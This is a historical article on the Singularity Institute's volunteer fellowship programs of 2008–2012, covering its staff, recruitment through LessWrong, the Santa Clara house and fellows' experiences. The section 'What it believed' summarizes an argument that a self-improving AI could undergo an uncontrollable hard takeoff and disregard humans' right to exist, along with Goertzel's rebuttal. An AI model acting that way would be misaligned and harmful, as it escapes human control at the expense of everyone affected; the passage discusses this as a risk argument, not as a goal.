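# The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows and research associates, 2008–2012

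## The Singularity Institute and its need for people

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small nonprofit in California that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. It started in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. From 2008 to 2012 it ran a string of programs for people who wanted to help and who would mostly do it for nothing. Visiting fellows were volunteers who stayed for anything from a week to several months, with the institute paying for their housing and food. Research associates, a title that came in with 2011, were outside researchers who worked without salary from wherever they lived. (A research fellow, confusingly, was something else: a paid researcher on the staff.)

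### Who ran it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, the institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to see getting such a machine to share human values as a problem, and most of the institute's research moved to it. While Tyler Emerson was executive director, from 2004 to early 2009, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, started an annual public conference called the Singularity Summit, and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor. The dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a later chronology with references.

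In 2008 the institute was also helping to fund OpenCog, an open-source attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who held the title of director of research, started the project with seed money from the institute and his own company. He later wrote, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), that he never directed any other research there, and that the connection weakened once Emerson handed over to Michael Vassar.

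That left theory, which very few people were working on. Carl Shulman, a longtime volunteer who joined the staff as a researcher in 2011, described the situation that year on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. The thread's title asked what the institute would do about its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Shulman wrote that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the work on the core problem and Marcello Herreshoff a smaller share, and that Yudkowsky had spent the last several years largely on blogs and a book.

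Vassar announced himself as president in a blog post, *Introducing Myself*, on 16 February 2009. He came from a music licensing firm, had degrees in business and biochemistry, and was splitting his time between Manhattan and Silicon Valley. He promised to build on the Summit and to publish more research, partly by giving grants to scholars elsewhere and partly by recruiting research fellows.

Anna Salamon, who had been working on a forecasting tool for the institute, took on the first screening of volunteers that spring. Yudkowsky seems to have been glad of it. In a comment on Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), he called her and the "Vassarian lineage" more effective cooperators than himself and said he could work with a much narrower set of people. Several people in the same thread recalled reading a document he had written around 2002, on what it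 would take to join his future programming team, and concluding that the institute had no use for them.

The staff was still tiny two years later. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute that February and noted four full-time employees: Vassar, Yudkowsky, Salamon and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey. Willey had arrived as an intern in September 2009, uncovered an embezzlement within about two months (the institute lost $118,803 to theft that year), and become chief compliance officer by December. Her quick rise suggests how thin the administration had been.

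### What it believed

The Singularity Institute based the case for its own existence on the possibility that people would build a machine better than they are at designing AI. Such a machine could improve its own design, the improved version could do the same, and the result might be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. In the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), Vassar wrote that machines with "stable, beneficial goals" could bring enormous gains. Without such goals, the institute regarded AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It used the term "Friendly AI" for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it changes itself.

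Goertzel knew these people well and disagreed with them. He complained that he had never seen a clear version of the full argument in writing, so he put one together from conversations and scattered posts. It has four premises:

- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could quickly drift into something with little respect for them.
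- Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" (massive self-improvement that people have little hope of stopping) is fairly likely.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Anyone who accepts all four has to conclude that building advanced AI without a proof of Friendliness will probably end the human race.

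Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but did not accept the others. He thought human values seemed robust, because they had already changed over time and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had clearly matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Such a proof would rest on a theory of physics that physicists might later revise, and it would need a mathematically exact goal to represent "safety", which nobody knew how to write down. He planned instead to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and study their ethics by experiment.

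He was defending his own project, OpenCog, after commenters told him they hoped it would fail. But the complaint about the missing argument was fair. When the institute was eleven years old, Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, wrote in the thread on rigor that a paper he had recently co-written was the first, apart from work by the philosopher David Chalmers, to set out many of the institute's main arguments in academic form.

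Decision theory is the study of which choice an agent should make given its beliefs and goals. Textbook decision theory assumes a fixed agent choosing among actions in the outside world. A self-improving AI can also rewrite its own code, including the part that makes the choices, and the institute wanted to know how such an agent could keep its overall goal stable through every rewrite. According to a biography from about 2008 on the Global Catastrophic Risks website, Yudkowsky's work at the institute was to extend decision theory to agents of this kind. A commenter under Salamon's rolling call wrote that nobody can hope to prove an AI is Friendly without a well-defined decision theory for it.

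As Goertzel pointed out, a person who accepts the argument should stop building AGI, stop publishing on how to build it, and look for a provably safe design. So the institute had work for mathematicians, philosophers and writers, but almost none for people who wanted to write AI code. One commenter under the rolling call asked why it recruited from an amateur site instead of from places like Google and IBM. Elsewhere in that discussion, Yudkowsky argued that people building AGI were working on a different problem altogether, and that writing code was pointless before knowing which code to write.

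### Readers as recruits

Yudkowsky hoped to find colleagues by writing about rationality well before the institute had any fellows. In April 2003 he told SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and related subjects, that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped a book on rationality would attract them. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had tried to teach people on the list to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, but it had not worked. He then did research alone and made less progress than he wanted. After that he set out to teach the thinking skills he believed the research required, until enough people had them for him to return to it.

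From November 2006 he wrote at Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was Robin Hanson. In February 2009 his posts there became the initial material for LessWrong, a community blog. In its list of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines preserves in part, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. By August 2011 it claimed more than 100,000 unique visitors a month for the site.

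Readers argued at the time about whether a blog was the right way to recruit researchers. In the comments on the rolling call, Yudkowsky told them that writing up his mathematics for publication was a lower priority than his rationality book. A commenter replied that some good technical papers would do much more to attract the one-in-a-million people he was looking for. Two years later, in the thread on rigor, a commenter told Shulman that the blogging had apparently not produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Shulman did not dispute this. He said that growing numbers of very talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, including some in AI doctoral programs, but that there had not been much of a core team for them to join.

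### Why volunteers

The institute could pay few people, but volunteers needed only a bed, meals and perhaps a flight. It also had far more ideas than finished papers. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, from spring 2009, lists questions on which somebody ought to write academic papers, including the speed of an AI takeoff and the economics of AI software engineering. Salamon reused the list word for word that December. Two years later, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were still waiting for an author, with the conceptual work already done. He was appealing for writers and may have overstated how complete that work was, since the ideas existed only in blog posts, e-mails and people's heads, but the shortage of writers seems real.

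The Summit also needed people. The first one, at Stanford in 2006, cost $110,000, and according to *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) the institute and its sponsors covered all of it. By 2011 the event drew about 1,000 people. A software developer from Sweden spent five weeks of his vacation at the 2009 summer program and worked on the Summit website for part of that time. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), Salamon told applicants that fellows would help at that August's Summit in San Francisco.

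The institute also hoped that some of the volunteers would become colleagues. The spring 2009 call offered "some possibility of staying on thereafter". In early 2011 staff told Karnofsky that the fellowship was mostly a way to have interesting people around for a few months, and they considered getting more people interested to be groundwork for a future Friendly AI team. In the extreme case, Muehlhauser went from first contact to executive director in nine months, by way of an unpaid fellowship.

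The programs changed shape roughly once a year.

| Dates | Form | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2008 | Summer interns | The institute's first intern program |
| Summer 2009 | Summer program | 15 LessWrong readers in a house in Santa Clara |
| From December 2009 | Rolling visiting fellowship | Stays in Santa Clara, usually of a week to three months, with room and board |
| Late 2010 to March 2011 | Visiting fellowship in Berkeley | The same program after a move |
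| June to mid-August 2011 | Rationality Boot Camp | A ten-week residential course in place of the summer fellowship |
| From 2011 | Research associates | Unsalaried outside researchers working from elsewhere |

People at the time used the labels more loosely than this. Muehlhauser calls himself both an intern and a visiting fellow for the same months of 2011. A participant in the 2009 summer program called it an internship, while Salamon dated the start of the visiting fellowship to June 2009.

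### The sources

People with a stake in the programs wrote most of the surviving sources. The calls for applicants are good evidence for dates, terms and the skills Salamon wanted, but what they say about results is advertising. Participants' comments and the travel diary one fellow kept in 2010 are first-hand and close to the events, but many of the comments were posted under the calls, where satisfied alumni were most likely to write. Little evidence about summer 2008 survives, and two pieces of it are brief, warm comments of this sort.

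Karnofsky's interview notes are the best outside check. He was deciding what to tell donors, and he doubted that the institute had the right team. Willey and Jasen Murray, who ran the fellowship, added corrections and comments to his text. Karnofsky noted that the money figures in it are rough estimates.

Critics could also be wrong. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) includes a note, added in 2014, admitting to a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. By contrast, Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about past organizational competence, or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He had little reason to concede this unless it was true.

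The institute's old pages have changed a little since they were published, evidently because somebody later swapped in new names. The copy of Vassar's announcement on MIRI's website uses the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" for the organization he was taking over, four years before it had that name. Web copies of the December 2009 call give an e-mail address at a domain where the institute had no website until 2013. An independent copy of the call, which Thomas McCabe sent to the SL4 list on 1 December 2009 under the heading *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, has the same opening paragraphs.

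## The summer programs of 2008 and 2009

### The interns of 2008

The institute took its first summer interns in 2008, Emerson's last full year as executive director. Their number, names and workplace are unknown. The chronology Timelines has a single line on the program, giving the year it began. An intern program fit part of the purpose that the institute declared on its tax forms from 2007 to 2009, which Timelines also quotes: to "foster the creation of a research community" around AGI and Friendly AI.

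Two people who had been at the 2008 program wrote about it in comments on Salamon's December 2009 LessWrong call for visiting fellows. One found the summer fun and very educational, and visited the 2009 program several times. Ideas this person had tried out on people at the two programs still informed their writing. The other was there both summers and wholeheartedly agreed with Salamon's statement that working with the group felt like learning to think. Neither mentioned a project or a paper.

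Some of the interns may have helped with The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could build their own forecast of advanced AI and its effects. This is only a guess, based on Salamon's involvement and the fact that work on the site started in 2008.

In the summer of 2008, Google Summer of Code, through which Google pays people to work on open-source software, funded 11 interns to work on OpenCog under Goertzel. They are easier to trace than the interns in the institute's own program, but they were a separate group, so the figure of 11 is not the size of that program.

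### Salamon's call in the spring of 2009

When Salamon posted *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, LessWrong was so new that a temporary ban on discussing AI there, due to last through April, was still in force. Her post was exempt because it was urgent. There was no program to join yet, and she explained that the institute was "seeing who's out there" and brainstorming. She added in brackets that a summer project now looked likely to go ahead.

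A reader asked what the hurry was and whether there were new projects. The reader had once tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky, but it had ended badly for outside and personal reasons. They had not seriously considered it since, mostly because they didn't understand the institute's short-term goals. They thought the last useful thing the institute had produced was "CEV, which was quite a while ago now". (CEV is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.) Salamon replied that summer suited people who were still in school and would be here soon, and that there would be new projects if there was a group of interns.

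She was therefore recruiting before she knew what the recruits would do, and her list of desirable traits is correspondingly broad:

- brilliance at math or philosophy
- a record of academic papers, and an understanding of how journals and grant applications work
- wide knowledge of science or social science, and speed in picking up new fields
- skill with people, writing or marketing
- organization, including reliability at mundane work with little supervision
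- fast, dependable programming on anything other than AI
- experience of running large projects or events
- unusual competence in some field that the institute needed without having realized it

She later added fluency in economics to the list. Applicants needed only one unusual skill if they were also rational and generally competent, and a person could qualify without any mathematics. Only the first few items on the list describe a researcher. The others would suit the institute's work as a small nonprofit with a website to build and a conference to put on.

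Applicants also had to be capable, rational and interested in helping to reduce existential risk. Salamon did the first screening by email, asking why they were interested, what skills they would bring and what evidence they had for those skills. A résumé and project ideas were optional. After some correspondence, she and her colleagues would decide whether to ask for more.

That gave her some evidence of capability and interest, but she did not ask for any particular evidence of rationality. She had to judge it from the letters and, for LessWrong regulars, from their posts. This was quick and free, but it meant that rationality, the hardest of the three qualities to measure, was judged at the first stage on one person's impression. The number of people who wrote to her is unknown, so there is no way to tell how selective she was.

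In an addendum, she offered "special consideration" to young applicants with "indicators of promise", but said the institute was mostly looking for people "who are older and have actual past success". The preference makes sense given the work she had in mind. Someone who has already published papers or run a conference can probably do it again, and such a small staff could not supervise many beginners. But she had chosen the summer because it was convenient for students, and people with past success tend to have jobs. She also did not mention pay, housing or the length of the stay. When she set out terms that December (room, board and airfare if needed, but no stipend), a reader replied that a month off work without salary would be difficult to manage.

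A year later Salamon had dropped the preference for older people. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* she did not mention age, and the applicants she wanted included people still "searching for long-term career paths that might help".

### Fifteen people in a house

The summer program opened in Santa Clara in June 2009. Salamon later described it in her *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* as 15 LessWrong readers in a big house with whiteboards. It is unclear whether she counted herself and other staff among the 15. They were probably not all there at once, since at least one came for only five weeks.

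The institute published biographies of its 2009 summer fellows, and Salamon pointed applicants to them in May 2010. One is preserved in an interview in *Travel diary, days 38-47* by Kaj Sotala, a fellow who arrived in April 2010. It describes Mike Blume as a doctoral student in experimental particle physics at UC Santa Barbara, with a physics degree from UC Irvine. Henrik Jonsson was the Swedish software developer who came during his vacation. Nick Tarleton worked on papers with Jonsson and Shulman, and Steven Kaas and Andrew Hay worked on one with Blume, so Tarleton, Kaas and Hay may also have been fellows. There is no comparable information on the ages, fields and countries of most of the group.

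Blume recalled that when he arrived, the household had a single car with a manual gearbox, which only Salamon could drive. He thought that just one other resident had a license, and he got his own at 24 so that he could help with the driving. This hints that the residents were young, since a group of the older, accomplished people Salamon had said she mostly wanted would probably have included more drivers.

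### Mike Blume

Blume's route to the house began when his roommate told him to read the webcomic *XKCD*. It mentioned the link-sharing site Reddit, where people were posting Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias. Blume still considered himself a Christian and found the essays very uncomfortable. He told Kaj that he had already been through the argument between theism and naturalism in his head but had shut it off, because atheism was scary and a new argument for Christianity might yet come along. The essays on bias and self-deception convinced him that he was fooling himself and already knew the answer.

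He kept reading the essays and recommended them to friends, only vaguely aware that their author did AI research for the Singularity Institute. When LessWrong opened, he began posting there, mostly to ask questions such as how to raise rationalist children and how honest to be with people who wish you ill. He became one of the site's more highly ranked authors.

Salamon and Steve Rayhawk then passed through Santa Barbara, and Salamon proposed a meetup for local readers. The next day she talked with Blume about existential risk. As he remembered it, she argued that when billions of people might die, someone with a one in a thousand chance of preventing it does as much good as someone who is certain to save millions. He went to the physics department's graduate office, asked for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara for the summer.

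The argument rests on expected value, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance of making the difference. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them comes to an expected 6.8 million lives saved, far more than almost any other career can offer. The gamble is equal to a certain rescue of 6.8 million people only if expected lives saved is the right thing to maximize, which not everybody accepts.

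The figure of one in a thousand is harder to defend. Blume did not say where it came from, and it may only have been an illustration. In her 2010 call, Salamon suggested that one person's chance might not be tiny, because so few people were working on the problem that a newcomer could plausibly "tip the balance". If, to use invented numbers, 50 people together had a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a catastrophe, an equal share would be one in a thousand. The weak point is the one-in-twenty figure, for which nobody had any data. Still, the argument can survive a large error here, since even at one chance in a million the expected gain is 6,800 lives, which would still be well worth a leave of absence.

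The expected-value argument fails if it is unclear whether the work helps or harms. A commenter under the 2010 call asked how the institute could justifiably be confident that its influence on the future would be positive. Its warnings might lead to regulations that prevent small, early AI accidents, and people might then grow complacent and fail to prevent a big one, whereas an early "AI Chernobyl" would have pushed governments to act. If an effort is as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it, its expected value is zero, no matter how many lives are at stake. Another commenter replied that nobody else was taking responsibility for the problem, and that unless somebody did, a good outcome would be a matter of luck. That is a reason for somebody to work on the problem, but it does not show that this group's work would do more good than harm, which nobody could have shown in 2009.

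A year after moving in, Blume told Kaj that people smarter than him seemed to put the chance of human extinction at about 60 percent, and that he was going by their view. He called this "aumanncy", after the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who each know what the other has concluded, cannot go on disagreeing. Deferring to better-informed people is often sensible, but the people Blume deferred to were presumably the ones he lived with, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

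By then Blume's leave of absence had become permanent. He said he had gone into physics for the sake of knowledge, an ideal he still found beautiful, but that "there were things that needed to be taken care of first". He met Salamon's third requirement, an interest in reducing existential risk, largely because she had talked to him about it. He fell short on one of the skills she had listed, since he had always struggled with organization and self-discipline, and he credited her with helping him improve. He did not mention answering her call, and his screening seems to have consisted of his posts on LessWrong and a conversation.

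### Henrik Jonsson

Jonsson already had a profession and kept it, spending his five weeks of vacation in Santa Clara with what he later called "the smartest and most dedicated people I have ever met". Of the participants whose backgrounds are known, he comes closest to the experienced worker Salamon had described. She had listed web applications for technological forecasting among the software she wanted built, and Jonsson, a programmer, continued work on one, The Uncertain Future.

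Beforehand, he worried most that he would not be nearly talented enough to contribute among the institute's staff and supporters. This turned out not to be a problem, although he still did not claim to be nearly as talented as most of the others. He thought his own advantage was the focus to keep working on projects. In a house of people with many ideas and little supervision, that focus was probably more valuable than he suggested.

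Another participant, who had also been unsure whether they could contribute, came as an intern that summer, enjoyed it, and by the end of the year had returned as a volunteer writing academic papers. In December, Salamon wrote that more than one brilliant, capable person had refrained from contacting the institute for fear of not being good enough, and she told readers to apply and let the institute be the one to say no. Her spring post, whose list of traits began with "dazzling brilliance" and ended with a preference for people who had already succeeded at something, had probably added to such doubts.

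### What she planned and what they did

In the spring call, Salamon had listed three plausible kinds of project, plus anything else that would improve people's understanding of the risks. The first was better forecasting of AI, using wide ranges of probability and drawing on psychologists' research on how people misjudge odds. The summer group worked on this by continuing an existing project, The Uncertain Future. The site first appeared around October 2009, according to Timelines, and the institute announced a beta version on 12 December.

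She also wanted papers that would start academic literatures on AI risk. She suggested writing about takeoff speed, the economics of AI software engineering, and "genie problems", in which a machine grants a wish literally, with results the wisher would hate. She also suggested asking which goals an AI could easily end up with, and what share of them would be foreign to human values. Participants did start writing papers. Jonsson had two collaborators, including the longtime volunteer Shulman. Blume contributed to the paper with Kaas and Hay, learned some economics and did some mathematical modeling. He then concluded that it made little sense for him to specialize in writing papers when Kaas was so much more productive at it, and switched to running the house's computers.

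That result was useful for Blume, who could try a role for a few months and drop it, but less encouraging for the plan. Salamon had asked for people with a history of successful papers, and neither Blume nor Jonsson described himself as having one. New volunteers had to learn the subject and how to write papers at the same time, and a summer is short for that. Jonsson reported that some of the projects he worked on were finished when he left and others were still going, but he didn't say which.

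The third idea was to construct or test courses in rationality. None of the participants who wrote about the summer mentioned doing this, but there are so few accounts that their silence is only weak evidence that nobody tried. They did describe a lot of informal learning. Jonsson read a "massive amount" of papers and books, and a participant commented in 2010 that they had come away understanding the field of existential risk and AI "rather than just guessing".

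Jonsson also remembered long discussions of strange decision theories and counterfactuals, a subject Salamon had not listed in the spring. By December, Salamon's sample of current projects began with research and writing on decision theory and anthropic inference, the study of what people can conclude from their existence as observers. She described both as "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

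## The rolling fellowship in Santa Clara, 2009–2010

After the summer of 2009, Blume stayed on at the house in Santa Clara, another summer intern came back as a volunteer, and Jonsson returned from Sweden for a second visit. In early December, Salamon opened the house to new volunteers year-round. Until the program moved to Berkeley about a year later, people came and went at times that suited them and the institute.

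### Getting in

Salamon described the arrangement as a "new and better version" of the summer program. Fellows would join the institute's projects, learn, and think about what to do with their lives in the long term. She listed six current projects as a sample. Two were research projects, one on decision theory and anthropic inference and the other on the academic papers about AI risk that she had wanted since the spring. The other four were for a wider public: a plan for a popular book, the editing and publicizing of The Uncertain Future, better posts and wiki pages on LessWrong, and popular articles and videos about the risks.

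Her criteria had also changed a little. In the spring she had wanted people who were rational, but now it was enough if someone "seriously aspires to rationality". She now asked for a passion for reducing existential risk, where before she had asked only for an interest. Her list of optional traits now began with management experience, social skills, and extraversion or an interest in building communities. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, which had headed the spring list, came fourth. She had also added a legal background and "cognitive diversity", meaning any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help a person notice what the group was missing. She did not explain these additions, but they look like a response to the summer she had just spent in a house with many clever people and too few organizers.

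To apply, people still sent an email explaining why they were interested and what skills they had, with evidence of those skills. Within about two days 19 people had written, by Salamon's count in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. She fell behind almost at once. When an applicant asked how long the wait would be, she apologized for leaving many emails unanswered and guessed that a first reply would take one to three days. Someone who had written on 10 January was still waiting when they asked about it in the same thread.

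Salamon had reasoned in the call that an extra application takes little time to glance at, while losing a capable applicant is a significant loss. This was true, but each applicant also expected an answer, and she seems to have answered them all herself.

She also gave some of them career advice. An 18-year-old who had just dropped out of high school asked in the thread which skills would make them useful to the institute in a few years. They read fast and remembered a great deal, but rarely understood the math. Salamon asked them, and anyone else who was serious about existential risk, to email her, because in her experience people chose much better paths when they talked them over with others. For the benefit of silent readers, she then gave some general advice:

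- Work on rationality.
- Study a subject that trains the mind, such as mathematics, physics or programming, or perhaps analytic philosophy. Programming may be the best choice, since it also earns money.
- Learn people skills, from tutoring and sales to building a team.
- Learn to keep track of details and finish things reliably, and exercise regularly.

Under the first heading she wrote that a person must both weigh evidence fairly in confusing cases, even when emotions are strong, and take the resulting conclusions seriously enough to act on them. She warned that the second ability is an asset only in someone who already has the first. If a person thinks as badly as 95 percent of the population, she wrote, acting on abstract conclusions about distant matters can make things worse. This was a sensible warning from someone whose conversation about existential risk had led Blume to leave his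 doctorate. It also helps explain why a group worried about AI spent so much effort on how people think.

Salamon was still taking applications in late March 2010. On 19 May, in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, she announced the last chance to come that summer. Stays would last from a week to three months, and the institute would pay for flights, room and board. Applicants needed to send only a résumé and a few sentences on why they were applying. Her first preference was now for people with start-up experience and other "instigators", who could enter an unstructured environment and create useful projects for themselves and others. Her second was for people who were good at creating community and had "an open heart".

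Salamon also mentioned a tendency to win math competitions, and a reader who had taught high school mathematics objected. In the teacher's experience, students who were good at competitions and little else often attempted only problems they were confident of solving, and struggled when a problem was too unlike the ones they knew. This was one teacher's impression, but the worry was reasonable for an institute whose main problems had no known solutions and in some cases no exact statement. The harm was limited because Salamon did not require a competition record and told readers that having some of the traits on her list was fine.

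Several readers commented that they had sent an email, and others upvoted their comments. One of them explained that people online tend to speak up only when they disagree, which gives a false picture of what a group thinks. A commenter who always posted as an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips asked whether it could apply too. A fellow replied that he would love to see its résumé.

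A visiting fellow cost the institute about $1,000 a month. Living expenses were moderately lower than that, and travel, including some international flights, accounted for the rest. Ten fellows for a year would have cost about $120,000, roughly what the institute lost to theft in 2009. Offering to pay their own way might improve an applicant's chances but did not guarantee a place, because space in the house and staff attention were limited. An expensive flight, from Australia for example, was no reason not to apply. People who covered their own costs could almost certainly visit for one to seven days. They could stay in the guest room and use the time to sort out their ideas about the risks or their career plans. They did not have to agree with the institute as long as they cared about evidence.

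Jasen Murray later took over the correspondence from Salamon. The copy of the December call that McCabe sent to SL4 lists Salamon's address, but the copy now on the web lists Murray's. The handover probably came after May 2010, when applicants were still writing to Salamon. Murray was certainly the contact by the turn of the year. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, a traveler who would be in San Francisco in January 2011 asked whether the Santa Clara house still existed and welcomed visitors. Someone replied that the program was in temporary quarters and that Murray arranged the visits.

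### Running the house

Much of what is known about daily life in the house comes from an interview with Blume that Kaj did for his travel diary around the middle of May 2010. By then, Kaj had been there since early April and Blume for almost a year.

Blume liked living there and preferred it to living alone. People sometimes made a mess or left the dishes, and the shopping trips were daunting. But he enjoyed cooking a pot of food for ten people, and on other nights somebody else cooked and he did not have to think about dinner. The house had interesting conversations at all hours, and someone could usually point him in the right direction on whatever he wanted to learn about.

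The residents also kept the place running. Blume had taken over much of the technical support and was passing some of it on to another resident, Louie Helm. Blume had set up a private copy of LessWrong, where fellows could discuss their projects in the posts and comment threads they were used to, and then a virtual private network so that people working elsewhere could reach it. He mentioned no need for secrecy, but Salamon's phrase about "non-dangerous aspects" of the theory implies that the institute thought other aspects were dangerous, and a private forum would have been useful for discussing those.

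The house also had a library. A returning intern was surprised that Salamon's December call had not mentioned it. When a reader who wanted to browse it from a distance asked for a catalog, a resident calling themselves the House Librarian promptly posted one as a spreadsheet.

Some of the work done in the house was only loosely connected with the institute. In the sunroom, Blume and Rolf Nelson were working on Nelson's start-up, Honest AI, a website meant to collect the most persuasive reviews for and against popular science books. Nelson wrote the part that gathered the reviews, and Blume wrote the part that visitors would see. Blume hoped the experience would get him a permanent programming job. He thought a steady salary would let him pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns. At the institute's prices, that would cost about $2,000 to $3,000 a month, a large share of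 most salaries.

Jonsson had the same idea. He spent his second stay mainly looking for a software developer job in the Bay Area, apparently successfully, so that he could donate part of his pay and live close enough to help with projects. Within a year of arriving, two of the best-documented participants of 2009 were preparing to fund the work. The institute had hoped to find researchers among its volunteers, but it was also short of money, so a donor who understood the work was a good second-best result.

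Vassar compared the house to a university, and Blume told Kaj that he didn't think Vassar was wrong. Blume thought the house's main purpose was to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard the problem of existential risk is. He thought every available strategy amounted to delegating that problem. Yudkowsky wanted to delegate it to a machine smarter than people. The alternative was to delegate it to a large, connected group of smart and capable people, who would keep working on it and find solutions nobody had thought of yet. Blume said that one of the program's main goals should be to "seed that community", and that it mostly did this well. He wanted it to get better at passing on knowledge and at making people disciplined and productive.

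If Blume was right about the purpose, a fellow could leave after two months without having written anything and still count as a success. Similarly, nobody expects university students to have repaid the cost of a course by the end of it, but universities have examinations. The fellowship had no comparable way to find out whether someone had become more rational or merely enjoyed the company, and the benefits Blume had in mind might take ten years to appear. This made the program very hard to criticize or improve.

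### Free days and points

Fellows could do more or less whatever they wanted with their days. Kaj said that some fellows, including him, had found this a bit hard to adapt to, but that he had grown to prefer it. Blume had no strong opinion because his work with Nelson was more structured.

In the spring of 2010 the house began using a points system to help people choose projects. Kaj called it a recent development in mid-May and promised a separate post about it. Blume, who had not used it, called it "pretty nifty" and explained that it let people pick their own projects while giving them some idea of which would be most valuable.

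Attaching points to projects lets the staff show fellows what the institute values while letting them choose their own projects. New fellows know their own skills and tastes better than the staff do, but have little idea of what the institute needs. If the staff assign tasks, they will often misjudge what suits a fellow, as they could easily have done with Blume, who had to try paper-writing before he settled on the computers. Fellows left to choose without guidance may pick something nobody wants.

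A list like that is useful only if its point values are accurate, and nobody could say with much confidence whether a good LessWrong post reduced existential risk more than a week of work on an academic paper. Points also tempt people to do whatever scores well. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. By coincidence, Thomas Colthurst, a fellow who came that summer, drafted a paper applying Goodhart's law to AI.

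The points appeared in the same few weeks as Salamon's appeal for people who could create their own projects in an "unstructured environment". It seems the institute had noticed that some fellows were struggling, and was guiding its current fellows while looking for new ones who would need less guidance. Neither measure took much staff time, which was the institute's scarcest resource.

### What three fellows made of it

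Kaj stayed the longest of the three and wrote the most. He told readers of the May 2010 call that some of his diary entries described what went on in the house and others were musings about his life and what he wanted to do after the program. One aim of the program was for fellows to think about their careers, so the musings were arguably part of the work.

Kaj also helped Yudkowsky, who was writing a book on rationality. One Monday during Kaj's stay, Yudkowsky came to the house and asked for people to watch him write and comment as he went. He wrote very slowly without the constant feedback he used to get on his blog posts, and he wanted to see if this would help. He wrote some of the book that day and asked Kaj to come to his place on Wednesday. With Kaj there, Yudkowsky broke his record for words written in a day. Kaj went back on Friday and agreed to come twice more the next week. He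 was not sure why Yudkowsky had picked him.

This was probably among the more useful things a fellow did that spring, because the institute was relying on the book to attract researchers. No call for applicants had mentioned such a job, and probably no one could have planned it, which is a fair argument for having intelligent people around with free time.

Colthurst came for a month in the summer of 2010. He thought of the institute as a "startup think-tank", still quite new and short of money and permanent staff, and he spent much of his stay on whatever needed doing that day. He helped someone learn to program in C, helped write a grant application to the National Science Foundation, proofread other people's writing and prepared for the Singularity Summit in August. The only substantial piece of writing he mentioned as his own was the draft on Goodhart's law.

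Colthurst learned two things he considered especially important. The first concerned AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. An AIXI agent considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could carry out the full calculation. Colthurst, mostly an outsider to AI, had not realized how important AIXI was, and he became convinced that it was a fundamental advance in the theory.

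The other lesson was about climate models, which he decided were extremely important because of what they showed about nuclear war. They suggested that even a small one, between India and Pakistan for example, could stop agriculture from working worldwide for over a decade. He would have trusted that result more if the models had been open source and written in tidier code. Global warming was not his reason, because he thought it would very probably take more than a century to kill everyone, even in an extreme case. His month at the institute, which worked on AI risk, had evidently included a good deal of discussion about other threats to civilization.

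Colthurst told friends afterwards that he had liked it. When he had to name the worst part, he chose the Bay Area's sourdough bread.

The LessWrong user komponisto stayed for only two weeks, also in 2010, and compared the visit to a LessWrong meetup of that length. They wrote a LessWrong post and a wiki entry among people who considered this a worthwhile use of time. They also took part in rationality exercises, changed some of their beliefs about AI and existential risk, and met people they had known only from the site, including Salamon, Kaj, Tarleton and Blume. Afterwards komponisto felt "in the network", which would make any future contribution easier. They still planned to do as well as possible in the fields they most enjoyed and give some of what they earned to reducing existential risk, much as Blume and Jonsson intended to.

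A LessWrong reader had said they were not considering applying because, as a fellow, they would have to stop telling Yudkowsky when he was being silly. Komponisto replied that Yudkowsky had no involvement in the program and probably did not know about the visit. Yudkowsky's sessions with Kaj show that he was not completely separate from the program, since he knew the house and went there when he needed help. But he did not run the program, and a short stay could pass without his noticing.

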